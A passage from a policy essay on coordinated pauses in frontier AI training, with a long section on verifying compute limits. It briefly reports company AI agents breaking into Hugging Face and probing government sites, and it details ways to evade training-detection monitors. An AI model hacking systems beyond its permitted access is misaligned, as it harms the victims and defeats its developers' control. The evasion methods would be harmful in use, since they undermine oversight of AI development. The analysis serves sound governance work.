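chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. The paper derives separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chances of disaster are:

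| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. Exceptions occur when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

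The researchers were surprised to find that information about rivals' capabilities can reduce safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader that learns its rival is close behind cuts corners. This is a problem for developers who now publish figures on how strong their base models are, because without an agreement, learning that two of them are nearly level could make both more reckless.

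The model describes a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products year after year. It also deals with what teams know about strength, but a company could prove that it was keeping a promise without revealing how strong its models were. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that less hostile teams might agree to be more careful than the race alone would make them. Even without an agreement, halving *e* would lower the 67 percent for five fully informed teams to 45 percent.

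### The July statement and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down, or specify how fast was too fast or when anyone should use the tools. The statement wasn't binding, and signing it was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

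The statement may still have made an agreement more likely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, a company's choice depends on what it thinks its rivals believe, so it helps that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed too.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. He found SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

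OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute needed for the inference it monitors.

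Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Axios* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes a narrower pause, covering some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments. Anthropic resumed most of this training after improving its monitoring and isolation.

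In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had added more safeguards. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

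Each company paused on its own and could resume whenever it liked. Each also had its own reasons to pause, because a developer whose agents are breaking into other firms' computers has to fix the problem whatever its competitors do. The pauses show that safety failures can temporarily make racing the worse choice, but they are weaker evidence that a company would hold back when nothing had gone wrong.

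The August pauses also mainly affected reinforcement learning and testing, which would continue under a limit on pretraining. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, rather than one-off decisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

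None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and doesn't establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company that already had similar controls would have to change little to comply.

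The accord did bring in Meta and xAI, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Companies that meet regularly can respond to each other's conduct, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single round of the game. But the accord does not commit them to any restraint on training.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a more ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), earlier in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that developers in democracies agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, which it could do on its own.

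The commitment costs developers some money and requires them to give up some secrecy. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computation every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

Rivals responded quickly. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. One company's promise led its closest rival to match it, as we would expect in a stag hunt. But an evaluator doesn't slow a company down much, so the promise was fairly easy to match. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that evaluators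 have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, testing, evaluators and speed. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. As he had argued in the first essay, regulation would also reach companies that would never cooperate voluntarily. In the table, regulation lowers the reward for racing alone, as long as the penalty is large enough and the authorities can catch offenders.

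In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The fullest account, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready in January. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others.

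Of the steps taken in 2026, this six-week delay comes closest to the proposal, because Anthropic held back a stronger base model while continuing to sell and use the ones it had. The delay bound only Anthropic, which can change its mind. It is hard to judge from outside how far the delay sets Anthropic back. If every later model is also delayed by six weeks, Anthropic loses six weeks of any lead, but it may recover some of that time through its smaller experiments.

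Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve that model's successors. This is a smaller sacrifice than a limit on frontier training, and the company could easily extend the trial if rivals adopted the same rule or abandon it if they didn't.

Investors did not seem to expect the delay to be expensive. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose 5 percent on the day the essay came out, though a single day's share price is weak evidence.

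### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The proposal builds on Pachocki's plan, from eight days earlier, to limit perplexity.

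Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not yet name a verifier, set the first limit, or specify what happens to a company that exceeds it. For now, OpenAI has committed to publishing its perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive, but the limits do not bind anyone, including OpenAI.

OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants public authorities to be able to block training or release. OpenAI's approach could work if companies are in a stag hunt and come to trust each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need a law like the one Amodei wants. A company unsure which game it was in would be safer with the law, if it also applied to the company's main rivals.

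OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. It also says that a developer that slows down on its own can't tell whether others are slowing down too. That doubt alone could keep companies racing even if they would all prefer to stop.

### The sceptics' case

Outsiders could see little of the pauses. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when its August slowdown had begun or when it planned to resume normal speed. Developers always have some time between large training runs, so a rival could not have told a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap. Rivals who can't see that a developer is holding back have no reason to hold back in return.

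Both companies also kept releasing top models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month it delayed its next pretraining run, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases are consistent with real pauses, because a released model has already finished training, and the proposal would have developers keep selling their existing models. But customers noticed little and the companies gave up little income, so the pauses reveal less about what the companies would sacrifice.

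The strongest evidence that developers might not keep to a limit comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have before it develops or releases more powerful models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a new version in February 2026 weakened the company's promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now had only statements of intent and no commitments. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic had dropped its last binding commitment before it filed to go public.

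This is roughly what we would expect from the table. A company that promises to stop regardless of what others do is agreeing to accept the 0 if they continue. It gives up little by making this promise while its safeguards are well ahead of its models, but would give up much more once the safeguards fall behind and it has to stop.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its message. The list, which Mowshowitz discusses, also includes Anthropic's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it very hard to hold back alone. But Amodei wrote in his second essay that a company that isn't the leader can still influence its rivals' safety practices, though less powerfully.

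In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the new scaling policy on grounds of flexibility and gave his own list of sacrifices. In his best example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks this probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a several-month lead.

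Amodei says that responsible practices help a company recruit staff, and that other companies become interested in a practice when candidates turn them down because of it. If he is right, a company can sometimes benefit from holding back alone, even when customers would never pay for its caution. However, when Anthropic withheld a finished model from the market, it could still use that model itself. Holding back the training of the next model means giving up more, and so far Anthropic has done that only for weeks.

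### Rivals outside the agreement

Some rivals may refuse to join. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's push to go faster. A US law could bind Meta but not, at least directly, developers in China. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using it regardless of the law.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The effect of a six-month halt by the leaders depends on how fast followers can advance without them and how much the leaders still improve their existing models. The table shows the followers' position at the end of the six months.

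| Followers' speed during the halt | If the leaders stand still | If elicitation keeps the leaders at half their usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3 months ahead | Level |
| Half speed | Level | 3 months behind |
| Quarter speed | 1.5 months behind | 4.5 months behind |

The three-month lead is an estimate from general benchmarks. AISI's tests suggest a seven-month gap for complete cyberattacks. With that gap, followers working at full speed would still be a month behind after a six-month halt, even if the leaders made no progress during it. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than a comparison of public models suggests. A six-week halt would erase at most half of a three-month lead.

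Developers behind the frontier may not be able to continue at full speed if the leaders stop, because some of their progress seems to depend on the leaders' models. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the website tokenfeed. A halt in the United States might therefore slow China too, since Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil.

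The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, considers whether US companies could therefore set the pace of AI development worldwide without a treaty. It admits that this is speculation, and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public US models. It also notes that Chinese developers have invented techniques that US companies now use, so copying can't explain all their progress.

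Followers' dependence on distillation should matter most once they catch up with the leaders. Until then, they can learn from existing models, which stay on sale under the proposal and keep improving through elicitation. If Chinese developers took three months to catch up at full speed, then progressed at half speed for the next three, they would finish the halt 1.5 months ahead of leaders who had stood still.

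The leaders would also need a lot of chips to stay ahead. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, largely because of American technology, and Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while negotiating with it on safety. The restrictions would let the leaders wait longer without being overtaken. They could also make an agreement with China harder, because China would be accepting limits from the same governments that were restricting its access to chips.

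Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them talk in an emergency but doesn't restrict training.

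A halt of six months or more by US companies alone could erase a three-month lead, unless followers slowed down a lot or the US companies succeeded in getting more out of their existing models. Shorter delays are much safer for the leaders, which may be why the only delay to pretraining so far was set at six weeks.

### A promise that depends on others

A company can promise to hold back if its rivals do, so that it doesn't have to choose between racing and holding back alone. Anthropic might promise not to pretrain a model past a stated loss for six months, as long as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did the same. If the promises took effect only when all five had signed, a company would risk nothing by signing first. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination of this kind is legally difficult and would need government support.

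Rivals can rely on the promise only if it states precisely who must join, which training is covered, when the limit starts and what would end it. Mowshowitz argued that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should state that condition openly. A vague condition gives a company an excuse to leave, because some competitor will always be making progress.

The companies would also have to detect violations soon enough to respond. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 3 a month to a company, while secretly breaking it is worth 4 a month until the others discover it and 1 a month from then on. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the contest ends for good, for example because someone gains a decisive lead, a company gains by cheating only if it can keep the cheating secret for at least 11 months. If the chance is 20 percent, 5 months is enough. The faster AI advances,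 the sooner the companies must detect cheating.

A penalty would help where detection is slow. Each company could put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. If cheating brought 1 extra point and had a 25 percent chance of discovery, the deposit would have to be worth more than 4 points to deter it. For companies of this size, that could mean billions of dollars, and they would need to trust whoever decided when a deposit was forfeited.

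The agreement would need a rule for rivals who never joined. If one of them passed the limit, the companies could allow themselves to match its model but not exceed it, and then apply the limit at the new level. This would protect them from falling far behind and still keep some restraint. If the agreement lapsed instead, a single Chinese model could free every company from the limit. The companies could also require three months' notice from any member that wanted to leave, so that it couldn't surprise the others while they were still keeping to the limit.

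A coordinated limit wouldn't work if a company preferred to race even when everyone else had agreed to stop. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause, but he also objects to pausing because he thinks AI has great benefits and developers can build it safely. Until he answers, his rivals don't know whether Anthropic would sign an agreement if they did.

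Anthropic could test whether its rivals would sign such a limit by first proposing a much smaller agreement. Before its next pretraining run begins in January, it could offer to delay the run by six weeks if OpenAI and Google DeepMind delayed theirs by the same amount, with evaluators at all three companies confirming the dates. If they refused, Anthropic could start on schedule and would have lost nothing by asking.

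## How compliance could be checked while models stay in use

An evaluator working inside Anthropic could probably confirm when a large training run began. Confirming that no other large run is under way anywhere is much harder, and keeping existing models in use adds to the difficulty. If an agreement shut AI data centres down, inspectors would only have to check that the power was off. Under this proposal, developers would run existing models on their chips day and night, and they could use the same chips to train the next one.

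### How training differs from use

When a company runs a finished model, the parameters stay fixed. Each copy fits on a small group of chips and answers its own requests, so it hardly needs to communicate with the other copies. A large training run, by contrast, uses many thousands of chips to update the same model. Each group processes part of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results and update the parameters before any of them starts the next step.

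Training a model leaves physical traces that distinguish it from running one. Far more data passes between the chips during training. The chips also need more memory, because they have to hold the proposed changes to the parameters and a record of earlier changes, as well as the parameters themselves. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two for running the model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the power use of the whole site rises and falls about once a second, because the chips all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results.

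Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, because most of its computation goes into running the model to attempt tasks. If attempts take up 90 percent of a run's computation and inspectors count only the updates to the model, the developer can use ten times as much computation as the limit seems to allow. Customers could also supply the attempts. A developer can train on a coding agent's paid work and the results of customers' software tests long after the work is done, and until then it has only served customers.

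*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), counts reinforcement learning as training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long international halt to frontier AI, and their draft treaty sets very low limits.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above this |
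| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Banned above this |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring above this |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored site above this |

The first limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under. People could still prompt existing models and build scaffolds around them, because neither changes the models' parameters. But the second limit would probably rule out the heavy reinforcement learning behind most of the recent gains at constant loss.

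### Counting and locating chips

Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to move all clusters above the limit into declared sites and submit a register of each chip's location and serial number. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Inspectors would compare the register with sales records and with the chips in the racks. New chips are fairly easy to follow because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the memory they need.

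Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are traced to an owner. They expect about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Scher and colleagues assume chips train with 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

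Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

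Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would make many visits unnecessary, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are being used for. One of the more promising methods that Scher and Thiergart describe is to limit the connections between chips. A data centre might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would have enough capacity for the text that a model receives and produces in use, but training across groups would require far more, because the chips would have to exchange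 parameter updates. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

How well slow cables work depends on the limit. At the speed assumed above, one group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so slow cables would be very effective against a large pretraining run. But the same group could reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days, so slow cables would do little to stop moderate reinforcement learning.

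Reinforcement learning across many groups would be harder, though not impossible. Suppose each group has an outside connection of 2 megabits per second, enough for roughly 60,000 tokens of text per second. Sending every group a new version of a one-terabyte model would take 46 days. But a developer can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged, and a one-gigabyte add-on would take just over an hour to send.

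Inspectors could also measure power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor on the supply cable of a single H200 chip recorded the current during permitted work, and software then flagged anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In one test, bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes alternated with ordinary use, much as they might if one chip handled both parts of reinforcement learning, running the model's attempts at tasks and updating the model based on the results. The monitor caught all 188 bursts, typically within 3 seconds. However, if a developer ran the updates on separate chips, the chips running the attempts would show only ordinary use.

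Earlier detection systems learned from labelled examples of AI training. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified undisguised workloads from their power use with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached 98 percent with measurements that chips already take of themselves. Detection fell below 50 percent against some disguises that the systems had not learned.

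Kimpson's method avoids that problem but depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could cause this by secretly training while inspectors made the recording. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

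A meter on a whole building's power supply would be easier to install. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator could hide training by making the steps very different sizes. The most effective version went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings but in only 13 percent of full days. In small experiments, it took roughly two to four times as much computation to train the model equally well. Nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real data centre. It detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so it might miss reinforcement learning with long gaps between updates.

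The draft treaty requires a site's owner to switch off its chips if inspectors can't tell what the site is doing. States that fear a secret project may accept this, but it would cut off the income from existing models that lets the companies in this proposal afford to hold back from training larger ones.

### Examining samples of the work

A developer could instead keep a log of every job on its chips, including the code, the data and the model's parameters before and after. Inspectors would pick jobs at random and run them again. If 1 percent of the log entries were false, checking 300 random entries would find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time.

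To check a model in ordinary use, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of its parameters and compare it with a list of approved models. Any training would change the fingerprint, so a developer that applied reinforcement learning to an old model would have to register the new version. Registration would be a good time for the safety reviews that such training needs.

The inspectors would then add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss this "compute accounting" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It has to be extremely accurate for the largest developers. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1 percent of them went unaccounted for during a 90-day period, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a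 limit of 10²⁶ would allow for a whole training run. A company could create such a gap by claiming that its jobs ran more slowly than they did, and Baker and colleagues list working out how fast a job should run as an open problem.

To repeat the jobs, inspectors would also need chips that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart say this requirement would be hard to meet.

To check a limit on pretraining loss, inspectors would have to run their secret test on the base model itself. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could let inspectors do this without seeing the model's parameters or revealing the test to the developer. A determined state might be able to break that protection, and the mode can't show whether the developer has a stronger, undeclared model.

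### Devices that cap a training run

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can count operations and sign the total with a secret key. A company could combine the totals from many chips to prove that training a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its key and could permanently disable the chip.

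The same device could enforce a limit by stopping a training run at a set total unless the owner had a licence to continue, while leaving the chip free to run existing models. Owners would have to install updates, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working. Such a limit would suit the proposal better than switching chips off or slowing the connections between them, provided the device could tell training from ordinary use.

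A developer might still split one run into several, each below the cap, unless the cumulative total carried over with the parameters from one run to the next. The cap would not cover older chips without the device.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these devices is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and expected the work to take another two to five years. The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies partly on similar caps and licences, and they also say the hardware isn't ready. The devices would almost certainly come too late for a first limit at Pachocki's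 window, which OpenAI could reach early in 2027.

### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators inside a company can answer many questions that sensor data can't resolve. If a power meter shows an unusual pattern, they can look up the job, read its code and ask the engineers what it is for. This is the most practical way to tell reinforcement learning from running models for customers. The company would declare its planned runs, the chips assigned to each and any later changes, and the evaluators would compare these with its internal records.

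The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests doing the same at AI developers, and having AI systems screen all the developers' code and report only possible violations. Limiting the reports in this way would protect trade secrets, but the inspectors would have to make sure that the screening covered everything and that nobody had tricked the AI. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. These statements would cost little but wouldn't stop a well-organised deception.

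Evaluators can miss whatever a company keeps from them, and evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI still lack the full access they were promised. Companies also choose and pay their own evaluators, who may hesitate to accuse a client. Members of an agreement could instead pay evaluators from a common fund and rotate them between companies.

Employees could also report violations. If 200 people know about a secret run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98 percent. With 20 people, the chance falls to 33 percent, and a company would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Rewards could make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews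 relatively ready to use, though they are unsure how well either would work.

### Better methods, scattered chips and finished models

All these checks become harder as training needs fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long it would take for a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today to shrink to various sizes.

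| H100s needed | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (satellites can usually find the site) | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 (looks like a hospital or hotel) | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 (fits in a container) | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 (no declaration needed under the draft treaty) | 8 years | 2.1 years |

This range is too wide to plan around. At the slow end, an agreement could last for years before hidden sites became its main weakness, but at the fast end it might need revising before inspectors finished their first count.

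Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many sites. Training normally requires fast connections, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that need less communication. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could then do the work of one site with 100,000, and satellites might miss all twenty. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled operator might disguise the transfers.

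Once a model exists, controlling it is much harder than preventing its training. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, along with advances in training methods. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, but governments could recover from a failure of the monitoring equipment.

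Barnett recommends tracking chips now, keeping their manufacture concentrated, and selling small customers computing time in large data centres instead of chips of their own. These steps don't commit governments to a halt, and they would also help enforce the milder limits discussed here, so the advice is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's view of the danger.

### Restrictions on research

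To slow the fall in computing needs, an agreement would have to restrict research as well as training. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, from interviews and search warrants to sting operations. Small experiments would be nearly impossible to detect, and about half the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

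Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people would need to be watched. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, effort on it would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow by at most about 12 percent a year. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends on people believing they would be caught.

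It also applies to human researchers, and AI models now do a growing share of this work. Scher and colleagues wrote that models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, makes their assessment much less certain. An agreement that allows unlimited use of existing models may therefore also allow much of the research that would undermine it.

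Software could check what people ask models to do and flag forbidden research, much as some developers already look for attempts to make biological weapons. But some work, such as building better graders, serves both safety and capability research. The software would also miss any model running on undeclared chips.

### A few companies or two rival states

A limit that covered only a few US companies would need much less verification than one that covered rival states. Scher distinguishes established developers, which are well known and generally obey the law, from secret government projects that inspectors may not suspect exist.

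| What members must show | A few US companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| They have no hidden chips | Sales and electricity records, with penalties for false statements | Inspections, monitoring of chip factories and intelligence work |
| Declared chips do no forbidden training | Evaluators who can read code and job schedules | Slow cables, sensors and repeated samples of work, or full access for foreign inspectors |
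| They do no forbidden research | Code reviews, signed statements and whistleblowers | Interviews with researchers, foreign auditors and intelligence work |

Military data centres would be especially hard to check under an agreement between states, because a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors in even if it has nothing to hide. Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But they were counting missiles and warheads. Data centres are harder to verify because a change of software can quickly switch them from running existing models to training new ones.

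Among companies, the checks would have to be almost continuous. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12 days, so evaluators who visited every 90 days could miss it. For a joint delay of six weeks, evaluators at each company with daily access to its job schedules would probably be enough, and the companies could arrange that within weeks. A limit lasting several years and including China would need many of the tools in the right-hand column. Governments could begin with inspectors and intelligence agencies, but most of the equipment that would let them check each other's chips without seeing each other's code is still at the research stage.

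## Whether competition law allows such an agreement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could probably set up checks on a joint six-week delay within weeks, but their customers or the US government could sue them for agreeing to it. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. AI developers compete largely by offering better models, so for customers an agreement to hold back the next one resembles a price rise. Someone paying $20 a month would get the old model instead of a stronger one until the delay ended, and that loss would be the same whether the companies acted out of greed or concern for safety.

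### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They use two main standards, which Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", meaning without asking what effect the agreement had. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

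A joint halt looks like a restriction of output, since the companies agree to develop and supply less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if a court classifies an agreement that way, a safety justification is unlikely to make it lawful.

The companies' lawyers would argue for the rule of reason. Courts sometimes apply it when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams do when they agree on the rules of the game. But in the leading case on that point, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football and still struck them down.

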